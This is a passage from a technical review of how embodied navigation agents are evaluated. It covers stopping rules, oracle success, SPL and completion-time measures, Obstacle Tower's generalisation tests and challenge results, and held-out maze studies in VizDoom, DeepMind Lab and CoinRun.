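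Object search needs further conditions for success, because objects have size and may be hidden behind other things. In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) set four conditions for an agent that must find any object of a named category. The agent must take the stop action, stand where a body of its size fits, be within a set distance of the object's surface (initially 1 metre), and have the object in view. They measured that distance in a straight line, which the 2018 group had advised against, but the visibility condition should rule out most cases where an agent succeeds from the other side of a wall.

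Even the visibility condition had two versions. That year's challenge on Habitat, a simulator of scanned buildings, required only that the agent be able to see the object by turning or tilting its camera. The challenge on RoboTHOR, a set of rooms that exist both in simulation and in reality, required the object to be in the camera's field of view when the agent stopped. An agent that stops beside a chair while facing away from it therefore succeeds in Habitat but fails in RoboTHOR.

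A simulator applies the rules for success more literally than a person would. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* reports a manual inspection of 1,000 episodes, in which the researchers found 21 that they considered successes but the simulator had marked as failures. This changes the success rate by about 2 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between many competing methods.

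### Who decides when to stop

The stopping rule can matter more than the threshold. *Semantic Visual Navigation by Watching YouTube Videos* (2020) tested agents in five unfamiliar homes, where they searched for a bed, chair, couch, dining table or toilet. Under one rule, the simulator ended the episode and counted a success when the agent came within 1 metre of the right kind of object. Under the other, the agent had to decide when to stop, using an object detector. The best agent trained on video tours succeeded in 79% of episodes under the first rule and 39% under the second.

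One comparison agent explored each home systematically but chose its directions at random. It still scored 67% with automatic stopping, and 29% when it had to decide when to stop. The 67% mostly measures how much of a home the agent could cover in the time allowed. This is a clear case of an agent stumbling on the target, which worried the 2018 group.

In *Visual Semantic Navigation using Scene Priors* (2018), a random walk's success rate in unseen rooms with familiar kinds of object rose from 3.9% to 36.3% when the researchers removed the stop action and let the simulator detect success. This is partly because a random agent with five actions, one of them "stop", ends its own episode after about five steps on average. Without that action, it can wander until it happens to reach the target. The trained agents also improved, the best of them from 13.4% to 56.9%, but the researchers trained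 them separately for each rule, so the two figures come from different networks.

Oracle success separates reaching the goal from recognising it. The oracle success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent comes within the threshold at any point, whether or not it stops there. It is the success rate that the same paths would have earned with perfect stopping. On the Room-to-Room test buildings, *Vision-and-Language Navigation* gives these results:

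| Who navigates | Success rate | Oracle success rate | Success ÷ oracle success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.4% | 90.2% | 0.96 |
| Trained agent | 20.4% | 26.6% | 0.77 |
| Random agent | 13.2% | 18.3% | 0.72 |

People who passed the goal nearly always stopped there. The trained agent did so about three times in four, but the rate was almost as high for a random agent, which had no information about the goal and picked a direction, made five forward moves and stopped. The trained agent's rate is therefore weak evidence that it recognised the goal.

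Later agents reached the goal far more often but still had trouble stopping there. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Qi and Wu, 2023) found differences of up to 9 percentage points between success and oracle success in four leading methods. In a related experiment, *Last-Mile Embodied Visual Navigation* (2022) let an agent continue after a mistaken stop, and its success rate rose with the number of stops allowed.

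Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, tested a system built around OpenAI's model GPT-6-Astra on 50 episodes of a version of Room-to-Room in which the agent moves freely. The agent came within 3 metres of the goal in 31 episodes (62%) and finished there in 26 (52%). In eight of those 26, it was still moving when it reached the 100-step limit, so only 18 episodes (36%) ended with a stop at the goal. Dai and colleagues report 52% as the success rate and separately give the 36%, which would be the success rate under the 2018 rules.

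A small difference in where the agent ends up can decide whether an episode counts as a success. One run failed because the agent stopped 3.04 metres from the goal. Another counted as a success because time ran out when the agent was 0.68 metres away, although its last decision had been to keep walking.

### The time limit

Many object-search tests allow 500 steps in every episode, whether the target is in the next room or at the far end of the house. The researchers behind *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* compared this with a limit that depends on the distance:

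maximum steps = 5 × (D/d + 360°/θ),

where D is the distance to the target, d the length of one forward step and θ the angle of one turn. For a target 5 metres away, with steps of 0.25 metres and turns of 30°, the limit is 5 × (20 + 12) = 160 steps.

The agents in this comparison build a map as they go and use simple rules to choose where to explore next. Some head for a corner of the map, and others head for the frontier, the edge of the area they have explored.

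| Agent | Success, 500 steps | Success, distance-based limit |
|---|---|---|
| Corner rule, large map, enhanced | 83.8% | 69.5% |
| Corner rule, large map, not enhanced | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| Frontier rule, large map, enhanced | 79.9% | 57.2% |
| Frontier rule, small map, enhanced | 79.6% | 61.0% |

Enhancing the map appears to make almost no difference to the corner rule with a limit of 500 steps, but it adds 6 points with the tighter limit. For the frontier rule, the two map sizes score almost the same at 500 steps, but the small map is 3.8 points ahead under the tighter limit. A generous limit gives agents time to recover from mistakes, which hides differences in how efficiently they search.

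SPL depends less on the time limit. For the first agent in the table, the success rate fell by 14.3 points but SPL only from 0.476 to 0.453. The lost successes had mostly been long detours, which contributed little to SPL in the first place. (The paper's text describes SPL as an average over successful episodes. These figures fit the standard average over all episodes instead, since removing long detours would raise an average over successes.)

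Practical considerations can also set the step limit. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) tested a real robot in a small laboratory and cut the usual limit of 500 steps to 200, having found that longer episodes were likely to fail anyway. It also ended an episode after 40 collisions to protect the robot.

### Objections to SPL

Two years after the working group's recommendations, Batra and colleagues listed several faults in SPL that experts knew about but others might not. They still kept the measure, arguing that replacing it was a separate job from defining the object-search task, and that if the field adopted a better measure, the task should use it too.

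SPL scores every failed run 0, whether the agent walks 30 metres and stops just outside the threshold or never moves. The 2018 group suggested also reporting the final distance to the goal. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) instead gives a failed run partial credit for the furthest point the robot reached along a reference route.

Judging each episode as simply a success or a failure also makes scores noisy. Batra and colleagues imagine an agent that walks almost the same path in every episode but, because its motors are imprecise, sometimes stops just inside the threshold and sometimes just outside. Suppose its path ratio is always 0.9 and half the stops fall inside. Each episode then scores either 0.9 or 0, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.45. Over 100 episodes the standard error is 0.045, although the paths hardly differ. The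 success rate is noisy too, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A confidence interval at least shows this noise. Scores at several thresholds would show that the agent misses by only a few centimetres.

Turning on the spot adds nothing to path length, so an agent can look all the way round before every step without lowering its SPL. Batra and colleagues also saw an advantage in this, because path length doesn't depend on how a robot's actions are defined and so allows comparisons between robots. Turning can still make up a large share of an agent's actions, and in the GPT-6-Astra test it accounted for 54% of them. The system had a success rate of 52% and an SPL of 0.489, which means that its successful paths were close to the shortest possible. Neither measure accounts for the number of actions, which averaged about 81 to cover 9 metres, or the number of calls to the language model,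 which was more than two per action.

Path length can also mislead when the simulator lets an agent slide along a wall after hitting it, as video games do for smoother control. Batra and colleagues describe agents that learned to exploit sliding. SPL adds up the straight lines between an agent's successive positions, and for these agents the lines cut through places where no robot could go. DeepMind Lab and some other platforms had sliding on by default. The organisers of the 2020 Habitat challenge switched it off.

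The most important objection to SPL for comparing benchmarks is that the same wasted movement lowers the score much more on short routes than on long ones. If an agent wastes 2 metres looking around at the start, its path ratio is 2/4 = 0.5 when the goal is 2 metres away and 20/22 = 0.91 when the goal is 20 metres away. Batra and colleagues conclude that SPL cannot support comparisons between datasets, or between parts of one dataset, whose shortest paths differ greatly in length. Human scores on each dataset, which the 2018 group suggested, would give a reference point but would not remove this effect.

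### Time instead of distance

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, argued that SPL is biased towards robots that turn on the spot. Such a robot halts at every corner, pivots and drives on, which keeps its path short. A robot that can steer while moving takes the corner in a curve, so it travels slightly further but arrives sooner. They proposed a measure based on time, success weighted by completion time (SCT). For a single episode,

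SCT = S · T / max(C, T),

where C is the time the agent took and T is the shortest time in which a robot with the same dynamics could have reached the goal. Finding T is harder than finding the shortest path, because it depends on the robot's top speed, how fast it can turn and which way it faces at the start. Yokoyama and colleagues estimated it with a planner that samples random positions on the map, joins them with arcs that the robot can drive, and keeps improving the fastest route it has found.

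The stop-and-turn and steering agents were trained with the same maximum speeds. To exclude differences in success rate, the comparison was limited to the 87% of test episodes in which all the agents succeeded. In those episodes, the slower stop-and-turn agent averaged 95 out of 100 on success weighted by path length (SPL) and 72 out of 100 on success weighted by completion time (SCT), while the best steering agent averaged 92 and 94. Over all episodes, the two had nearly the same SPL, 87.9 and 88.1, because the steering agent succeeded more often.

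Tests on a real robot in an apartment gave a similar picture:

| Agent | Time (s) | Distance (m) | SPL | SCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops to turn | 74 | 6.8 | 91 | 37 |
| Steers while moving | 48 | 7.0 | 89 | 57 |

These are averages over only two routes with three trials each. The difference in SPL is well within the variation between runs, but the difference in time is not. The real-robot test therefore shows clearly that SPL did not reflect a large gain in speed, while the evidence that SPL favours the slower robot comes from the simulation.

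An SCT score depends on which robot's best time is used as the standard. Yokoyama and colleagues compared both agents with the steering robot's best time, so the slower agent scored lower. If they had compared each robot with the best time its own dynamics allowed, a less agile robot driven perfectly would have scored 100. SCT also still counts each episode as either a success or a failure, so near misses score zero and the results remain noisy.

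### What papers report in 2026

Success rate and SPL are still the standard pair. *FSUNav* (2026) uses only these two in its simulated tests, and *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) adds the time per task and the cost of calls to commercial AI models. *ADAPT* (2026), which studies robots that navigate unlit factories by sound and depth, also reports the final distance to the goal and success weighted by the number of actions, which, unlike SPL, penalises turning on the spot. None of the three papers reports SCT.

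The shared names conceal different rules. *OpenFrontier* (2026) uses Habitat's success test and leaves out episodes in which no walkable path to the target exists. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), on agents that must find an object in order to answer a question about it, ties the step limit to the length of a reference route. The distances vary as well:

| Work | Stop within | Further rule |
|---|---|---|
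| *FSUNav* | 1 m | none stated |
| *OpenFrontier* | 1 m | target visible if the agent turns or tilts its camera |
| *Answering Without Arriving* | 1.5 m | step limit of 3 times the reference length |
| *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* | 2 m | none stated |
| Dai and colleagues | 3 m | being there when time runs out also counts |

The off-road paper's formula for SPL also lacks the maximum in the denominator, so a robot that takes a shorter path than the reference route can score above 1.

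Evaluating agents that follow written directions requires a measure of whether they took the route described. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) includes oracle success and normalised dynamic time warping in its list of measures. Normalised dynamic time warping aligns the agent's path with a reference path and gives a score near 1 when the two stay close together. It is reported less often than the older measures. Dai and colleagues tabulate 41 results on the free-moving version of Room-to-Room, including their own. All 41 include a success rate and an SPL, and 39 include an oracle success rate, but only 17 include a score for following the route.

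*NavTrust* (2026) adds a measure of robustness, the average fraction of its normal success rate or SPL that an agent keeps when its inputs are corrupted. An agent that succeeds in 60% of normal episodes, and in 45% and 30% under two kinds of corruption, keeps 62.5% of its performance. Like the generalisation gap, this ratio can make a bad agent look good, because an agent that succeeds in 2% of episodes with or without corruption keeps 100%. *NavTrust* therefore also reports the absolute scores.

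## Obstacle Tower and its three grades of generalisation

Success rate and SPL suit tasks with one goal per episode. Obstacle Tower, which the game-engine company Unity Technologies released in 2019, instead scores an agent by the number of floors it completes. Its designers at Unity and New York University also proposed three ways to test an agent: on the tower where it trained, on new towers, and on new towers with an unfamiliar look.

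An episode starts on floor 0 with a time limit. Completing a floor or collecting a time orb adds time. The episode ends when time runs out, when the agent hits a pit or an enemy, or when it reaches the top. The agent can never go back down. It receives a small colour image from a third-person camera, the number of keys it holds and the time left. At each step it can move forward or back, move left or right, turn the camera either way, and jump. Each control also has a "do nothing" option, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible actions. The reward is 1 point per floor. A dense version adds 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key.

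### How the generator builds a floor

Every floor begins as a mission graph, a plan of which rooms exist and which ones the agent must pass through to reach the others. Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, in *The Obstacle Tower*, the first version of their paper, describe seven types of room: start, exit, key, lock, puzzle, lever and normal. Each room has an access level, the minimum number of locks or puzzles that the agent must get past to reach it. The generator starts with a start room joined directly to an exit and expands this graph with eight grammar rules, each of which replaces a small pattern of rooms with a larger one. The paper illustrates four of them:

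| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| AddNormal | puts a normal room between two connected rooms |
| AddKeyLock | puts a locked room between two connected rooms, and a key room on the near side of the lock |
| AddPuzzle | puts a puzzle room between two connected rooms |
| AddNormalKey | puts a normal room in front of a key room |

Here is a small floor built from three of these rules. The letters stand for start (S), exit (E), key (K), lock (L), normal (N) and puzzle (P), and the numbers are access levels:

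```
Beginning:            S0 - E0
After AddKeyLock:     K0 - S0 - L1 - E1
After AddNormalKey:   K0 - N0 - S0 - L1 - E1
After AddPuzzle:      K0 - N0 - S0 - L1 - P1 - E2
```

The agent starts in the third room of the chain. It has to walk away from the exit to fetch the key, return, unlock the door and solve the puzzle. An agent that always heads for the exit would get stuck at the lock.

A "recipe" sets the order of the rules and lets the generator repeat some of them at random. Recipes for higher groups of floors produce more complicated graphs. Locked doors first appear on floor 5.

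The generator then places the rooms on a square grid, beginning with the start room. Each new room goes to the north, south, east or west of an earlier room with the same access level. The generator puts a solid wall between rooms that are neighbours on the grid but not connected in the graph, because a door there could let the agent skip a lock. This would happen, for example, if the puzzle room above had a door to the normal room on the way to the key. The generator can also add rooms to complete a connection that would otherwise be impossible, and it starts again if it cannot produce a valid floor.

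The generator fills each room from a template, which is a grid of 3×3, 4×4 or 5×5 characters. Each type of room has its own set of templates. Some characters stand for a particular object, and others for a category from which the generator picks at random. In a puzzle room, the agent must push a block to a marked place while avoiding obstacles.

Finally, the generator chooses one of five visual themes (Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern or Future) and sets the direction, strength and colour of the light. The theme determines the shapes of objects as well as their textures.

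According to the first version of the paper, two towers with different seeds are extremely unlikely to share an identical floor. But they use the same grammar, templates and themes, so a new tower mostly rearranges parts the agent has already seen.

### The three schemes

Juliani and colleagues call their three tests "no generalization", "weak generalization" and "strong generalization":

| Scheme | Training | Test |
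|---|---|---|
| None | one fixed tower | the same tower |
| Weak | 100 tower seeds | five held-out seeds, five times each |
| Strong | 100 tower seeds, some themes left out | five held-out seeds with a held-out theme, five times each |

The weak scheme is a same-generator test. The strong scheme is a shifted test in which only the appearance changes, while the grammar and room templates stay the same. In the paper's strong test, agents trained on the Ancient and Moorish themes and were tested on the Industrial theme.

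The five repetitions on each tower should come from five separate training runs. Some later researchers instead ran one trained agent five times, which also produces 25 episodes but leaves out the variation between training runs.

### What people and the first agents scored

Fifteen Unity employees volunteered to play the game. They had no particular experience with games of this kind, and their first five minutes of play counted as training. The table gives the average number of floors completed, with standard deviations in brackets:

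| Scheme | Practice | Test | Highest floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 (2.9) | 15.2 (2.9) | 22 |
| Weak | 12.3 (2.9) | 15.6 (3.5) | 21 |
| Strong | 12.0 (6.8) | 9.3 (3.1) | 20 |

People did better on new towers than they had in practice, presumably because they were still learning the game. They did worse with a new theme. The highest floor reached in the strong test, 20, is puzzling because it is more than three standard deviations above the average of 9.3. With at most fifteen players, that is possible only if nearly all the others had almost the same score. The 20 may come from the practice phase, where scores varied much more.

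Juliani and colleagues then trained agents with two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from fresh episodes and limits how far each update can change the policy. Rainbow stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Both ran for 20 million steps with settings designed for Atari games, in an early version of the tower with 25 floors. The agents received the dense reward because they had learned little with the sparse one. Some trained on one tower and others on 100:

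| Test | PPO, one tower | PPO, 100 towers | Rainbow, one tower | Rainbow, 100 towers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tower | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| New towers | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| New towers, new theme | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

When trained on one fixed tower, Rainbow completed 7.0 floors there but only 1.0 on new towers. Juliani and colleagues suggest that it had memorised the route to the keys and locked doors, much as earlier agents had memorised mazes. When trained on 100 towers, it completed fewer floors on the fixed tower (4.8) but more on new ones (3.4). These agents could not get past the locked doors on floor 5, possibly because they had no long-term memory of which doors they had found locked.

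PPO trained on 100 towers completed 1.0 floors on the fixed tower and 0.8 on new ones. The difference was only 0.2 because the agent had hardly learned to climb.

With a new theme, even the better Rainbow agent fell to 0.8 floors. All four agents scored between 0.6 and 0.8, too close to rank them. The paper gives no score for random play, so it is unclear how much of their skill carried over to the new theme.

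In the first version of the paper, Rainbow trained on 100 towers for 10 million steps, then completed 3.2 floors on new towers and 1.6 with a new theme. In the later version, it trained for 20 million steps and completed 3.4 and 0.8. Longer training may have made the agent rely more on the familiar themes, but with so few test towers, the drop from 1.6 to 0.8 could also be chance.

### How much five test towers can show

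Rainbow's score of 3.4 on new towers has a standard deviation of 1.1. If this describes the variation between the five towers, the standard error is 1.1/√5, or about 0.5, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.8 floors. Episodes in the same tower share its easy and difficult rooms, so treating all 25 episodes as independent would make the interval too narrow, at roughly 2.9 to 3.9. Five towers are therefore enough to show that training on 100 towers beat training on one, but too few to distinguish a score of 3.4 from one of 3.2.

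Even these intervals need some caution. One entry in the published table has an average of 0.6 floors and a standard deviation of 0.0, which is impossible across single episodes because each ends after a whole number of floors.

Testing on five towers may also miss an agent's rarer weaknesses. If an agent always fails in one arrangement of rooms that occurs in 10% of towers, the chance that none of the five test towers contains it is 0.9^5, or 59%. Testing on more seeds, which are easy to generate, would reduce that chance, but repeating runs on the same towers would not.

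### The 2019 challenge

Unity used the weak scheme for a public competition, the Obstacle Tower Challenge. Entrants had 100 towers for training and submitted their agents for testing on five hidden ones. Unity left out the strong test because its own agents had "performed catastrophically" with a new theme, according to its *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*. The same rules generated all the towers, so the entrants' agents faced "no big surprises".

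The first round ran from February to April 2019 with the 25-floor tower. According to Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge Round 2 begins today*, more than 350 teams submitted over 2,000 entries. Forty-four teams qualified for the second round by averaging at least five floors. Of these, 33 averaged between 5.0 and 5.6, which suggests that the locked doors still stopped most agents.

The second round, from May to July, had 100 floors, with enemies, more complicated floor plans and distracting television sets. Unity also fixed bugs, some of which had come to light only because agents had learned to exploit them, and moved the reset button in puzzle rooms so that agents were less likely to press it by accident. Scores from the two rounds are therefore not strictly comparable. The final results were:

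| Place | Entrant | Average floors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alex Nichol | 19.4 |
| 2 | Compscience.org | 16.0 |
| 3 | Songbin Choi | 13.2 |
| 4 | Joe Booth | 10.8 |
| 5 | Doug Meng | 10.0 |
| 6 | UEFDL | 10.0 |

Nichol first trained a network to recognise objects such as boxes and doors, which gave his agent a record of what it had seen in the last 50 steps. The agent then learned to imitate recorded human play. Finally, it trained with a version of PPO that kept it close to the imitated behaviour while it learned to earn more reward.

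Each entry's average probably comes from only five episodes, one per hidden tower. All the published averages in both rounds are multiples of 0.2, and averages over 25 episodes would usually include finer fractions. The gap between 19.4 and 10.0 is too large to be luck, but an entry averaging 10.8 would have climbed just four more floors over all five episodes than one averaging 10.0.

Entrants also got some information about the hidden towers, because they could submit repeatedly and see their agent's result on each test seed. This let them choose a design partly by its test scores. Teams submitted only about six entries on average in the first round, which limits this effect for most of them.

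Unity compared Nichol's result with that of experienced human players. His result of 19.4 floors exceeds the 15.6 that employees reached in the weak test, but those employees had practised for five minutes in the earlier version of the tower. Choi, who became an expert while recording his own play for his agent, put a human player's level at around floor 30.

### PPO Dash and the choice of actions

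The fourth-placed entrant, Booth (2019), also described his first-round agent in detail in *PPO Dash*. He took the algorithm that had completed 0.8 floors in Unity's tests and raised its score to 10.0 on both the validation towers and the hidden ones. Among other changes, he cut the 54 actions to eight, gave the agent memory, increased the reward for solving puzzles and added a bonus for finishing a floor quickly. He also trained it for 200 million steps, ten times as long as Unity had.

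Booth then made some of the changes separately and trained each version three times for 10 million steps:

| Version | Average floors |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.21 |
| Fewer actions | 4.49 |
| Training settings from a similar 3D maze | 1.94 |
| Fewer past images as input | 1.24 |
| Memory | 1.11 |

Only the smaller set of actions made a clear difference. Booth warns that 10 million steps may be too few to reveal the value of the other changes. In the full training, his agent reached 9.2 floors without memory and 10.0 with it.

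Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that the choice of actions mattered in Obstacle Tower. Kanervisto and Hautamäki had belonged to UEFDL, the team that finished sixth. In their experiments, every agent that could walk backwards learned more slowly than those that could not. An agent that acts at random at first will often step forward and then back, so it explores very little. Booth's results are less consistent with this, because his set of 27 actions left backward movement unrestricted yet did as well as his set of eight. However, he trained only one agent with each set.

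These results make scores on held-out towers harder to interpret. Removing useless actions makes the task easier to learn, so an agent's held-out score can rise even if its ability to transfer skills to new towers stays the same. The amount of training also varied, with Compscience.org using 10 billion steps, 500 times as many as Unity's baseline. Readers need the agent's score on its training towers as well to separate better learning from better generalisation, but the challenge rankings do not include it.

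### Why floors completed is not a success rate

Booth's agent had a validation score of 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.0, because in every episode it completed floors 0 to 9 and then failed on floor 10. An agent with a 91% chance of completing each floor it reached would also average about 10 floors, but it would fail on floor 0 in 9% of episodes and get past floor 10 in about 35%.

In general, let p₀ be the chance of completing floor 0, p₁ the chance of completing floor 1 after reaching it, and so on. Then

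expected floors = p₀ + p₀p₁ + p₀p₁p₂ + …

If every floor is equally difficult and the tower is tall, the sum comes to p/(1 − p):

| Chance of completing each floor | Expected floors |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 96% | 24 |

Raising the per-floor success rate from 95% to 96% adds five floors, while raising it from 80% to 81% adds about a quarter of a floor. An extra floor therefore reflects a smaller improvement in success rate the higher the agent already climbs. In the real tower, higher floors are also harder, and time saved on early floors can be used later, so there is no simple way to convert floors into a success rate.

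Dividing the number of floors completed by the height of the tower does not give a success rate either. Nichol completed 19.4 out of 100 floors, but if success meant reaching the top, his success rate would be zero. Such fractions can also mislead when papers report them differently. *Unity* (2018), a paper about the company's platform for training agents, has text that includes the later challenge results and describes the baseline as completing five of 100 floors on average. The baseline agents in the Obstacle Tower paper had played in towers of 25 floors and averaged at most 3.4 floors in unseen towers. Human-normalised scores divide by human performance instead, but they still treat every floor as equal.

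A better summary would give the success rate for each floor, measured as the share of episodes in which the agent completes it. This would show immediately that Booth's agent had stopped at floor 10.

### Three themes for training, two for testing

The first agents were so weak that their failure with a new theme was hard to interpret. Pleines and colleagues (2020), in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, repeated the test with a more capable agent. They trained it from scratch by reinforcement learning, on towers with the Ancient, Industrial and Modern themes, and kept Moorish and Future for testing. Each episode stopped after ten floors at most. (They write that the top six entries in the challenge had all used human demonstrations. Unity's summaries describe demonstrations as part of the training for only three of the six: Nichol, Choi and Booth.)

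| Test | Average floors, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Training seeds, familiar themes | about 8.66 |
| New seeds, familiar themes | about 6 |
| Unfamiliar themes | 1.15 and 0.93 |

The agent climbed about 2.7 fewer floors when the layouts were new. The ten-floor limit may hide part of that gap, because the agent might have climbed further in its training towers without it. New themes reduced its climb by nearly five further floors. This is stronger evidence than Rainbow's fall from 3.4 to 0.8, because this agent climbed unfamiliar towers reasonably well but lost most of that ability when the appearance changed.

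An agent's performance under the weak scheme therefore gives little indication of how it will do under the strong one. An agent that completes six floors in new towers may have learned only what doors and keys look like in the three training themes. Training on three themes instead of two did not solve the problem, perhaps because three are too few to learn what doors have in common across styles. The held-out themes might also be inherently harder, but testing this would require training an agent on them.

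### The highest score so far

The best published result on new towers is 23.6 floors, reported in *PyTorchRL* (Bou and De Fabritiis, 2020), a paper about their software library for reinforcement learning. Their agent trained on the usual 100 seeds for about 11 days, gathering more than 500 million frames. De Fabritiis had been on the Compscience.org team that came second in the challenge.

The library's documentation, PyTorchRL's *Unity 3D Obstacle Tower Environment*, describes training an agent that had memory and only six actions, none of which moved it backwards. The agent earned an extra point for picking up a key and 1.5 points for pushing a box to its target, with tiny rewards for spotting boxes and their targets. Each episode started on a random floor no higher than the highest one reached in the previous episode, so the agent could practise on high floors without climbing to them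 every time.

The score of 23.6 is not directly comparable with Nichol's 19.4. Bou and De Fabritiis regularly saved copies of the agent during training and tested each copy five times on five held-out towers. They kept each copy's highest average, and 23.6 is the best result among all the copies. If the average varies by about one floor between attempts, choosing the best of five adds roughly 1.2 floors, and choosing among copies adds more. They report that the agent's scores were also consistently above 19.4, so it probably was better than Nichol's, but by less than the 4.2-floor difference between the two scores. Choosing the copy on separate validation towers would have avoided the problem.

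Bou and De Fabritiis tested only on new seeds, without holding out a theme. Nobody appears to have published a higher score between 2021 and December 2026, so the record dates from 2020 and is poor evidence of how high a current agent could climb.

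## Held-out layouts in VizDoom and DeepMind Lab, 2019

In 2019, the year Obstacle Tower was released, two groups ran held-out tests on the older maze platforms, VizDoom and DeepMind Lab. Beeching and colleagues trained VizDoom agents on 256 mazes and tested them on 64 others from the same generator. Fortunato, Tan and colleagues at DeepMind varied more than the layout in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019), testing agents in mazes of new sizes, with goals in a part of the maze where no goal had appeared in training.

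### Four tasks in VizDoom

Beeching and colleagues wanted tasks for laboratories without a supercomputer, and they chose VizDoom for its speed. Their comparison of simulators credits it with more than 3,000 images a second on one processor core, against about 200 for DeepMind Lab. An agent could train in under a day on one mid-range graphics card. VizDoom's own eight scenarios were no use for measuring generalisation, so the group generated mazes for four new tasks:

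| Task | What the agent has to do | Main rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | find the exit | 1 for the exit |
| Find and return | find an object, then go back to the start | 0.5 for each half |
| Ordered k-item | collect k objects in a fixed order | 0.5 for a correct object; a wrong one costs 0.25 and ends the episode |
| Two colour correlation | collect only objects that match the colour of a totem in the centre | 0.1 for a correct object |

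In the colour task the agent also loses health at every step. A correct object restores 25 points of health and a wrong one removes 25, so an agent that never looks at the totem soon dies.

### Choosing the number of training mazes

Beeching and colleagues tested the labyrinth task with 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 training mazes to decide how many to use. They did three training runs for each number and tracked the score on 64 held-out mazes during training. With 16 or 64 training mazes, the held-out score rose and then fell, while the agent kept fitting its training mazes more closely. With 256 and 1,024, the held-out score levelled off at the same value. They chose 256 for all four tasks.

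The paper mentions no validation set, and the group chose 256 mazes based on held-out scores. This probably did little harm, because there were only four options and the group took the smaller of two that did equally well. A validation set would have mattered more with 16 or 64 mazes, where the held-out score depends on when training stops.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison covered only the labyrinth, the easiest of the four tasks, so it did not test whether 256 mazes are enough for an agent that also has to remember its way back.

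### Maze size matters more than the split

These are the success rates for the two tasks that Beeching and colleagues ran at several maze sizes:

| Maze size | Labyrinth, training | Labyrinth, test | Find and return, training | Find and return, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% |
| 9×9 | 98.1% | 97.4% | 87.0% | 81.6% |
| 11×11 | 95.2% | 90.1% | 70.9% | 64.0% |
| 13×13 | 84.1% | 79.8% | 57.7% | 52.9% |

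The agent's score falls by 19.7 percentage points on the labyrinth test and 42.2 on find and return between the smallest mazes and the largest. The gap between training and test mazes never exceeds 6.9 points. At size 13, having to walk back to the start lowers the test score by another 27 points. A success rate such as "80% of unseen mazes" therefore depends more on maze size and the task than on whether the mazes are unseen.

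Some of the size effect has little to do with navigation skill. The time limit is 2,100 steps at every size, which gives agents roughly 12 steps per unit of area in a 13×13 maze and 43 in a 7×7 one. Training also stopped after 200 million observations at every size, and Beeching and colleagues say that agents had not finished learning the harder versions by then.

The gap is hard to measure, because at a success rate near 80% a test on 64 mazes has a standard error of about 5 points. The published error of 1.9 points at size 13 doesn't include this, because it describes the spread between three training runs. Taken alone, the 4.3-point gap at that size could be due to chance. But the test score is lower in all eight comparisons in the table, which would be unlikely if there were no gap.

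Find and return has a gap of 3.6 points even at size 7, compared with 0.3 for the labyrinth. This may be because 256 mazes were enough for the easy task but too few for the harder one, though nobody repeated the comparison of training-set sizes to test this.

The ordered k-item task is another case where the gap between training and test scores nearly disappeared because the agent had hardly learned the task. With two objects, the agent scored 0.968 per object in training and 0.932 in the test, but with eight it scored only 0.084 and 0.083. In the easiest version of the colour task, the agent survived slightly longer in the test mazes than in the training mazes, 1,941 steps against 1,903.

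Beeching and colleagues report no score for random play. With 40% of the walls removed, an agent moving at random would presumably find the exit of a small maze fairly often in 2,100 steps, so it is unclear how much of the 99.5% score required skill.

### Thousands of levels in 2D

A few hundred mazes look very few beside the numbers from 2D games. The gap that remained at 16,000 CoinRun levels came from a small network with three convolutional layers. Cobbe and colleagues trained a deeper network as well, and its gap closed much sooner (scores are percentages of levels solved):

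| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

At 4,000 levels the gap is 11.8 points for the small network and 1.8 for the deeper one. The number of layouts needed to close the gap therefore depends on the network and the training method as well as the game. With 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues narrowed the gap using standard remedies such as penalising large weights or masking random patches of the image. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more than any of these. Added randomness worked better here than sticky actions did in Zhang and colleagues' grid mazes, and Cobbe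 and colleagues expect its benefit to vary widely between environments.

They also built a maze task, RandomMazes, which is closer to the VizDoom experiment. Kruskal's algorithm generates square mazes with sides of 3 to 25 cells. The agent sees only the 9×9 patch of cells around it, from above, so it has to explore. It has 500 steps to reach the goal.

| Training mazes | Training score | Held-out score |
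|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

In DeepMind Lab, training on 1,000 mazes left a gap of 24 points between training and held-out mazes, and closing it took about 128,000 mazes. In VizDoom, the gap on the labyrinth task was at most 5 points with 256 training layouts. The length of training can't explain the difference, since it was 256 million steps in one study and 200 million observations in the other.

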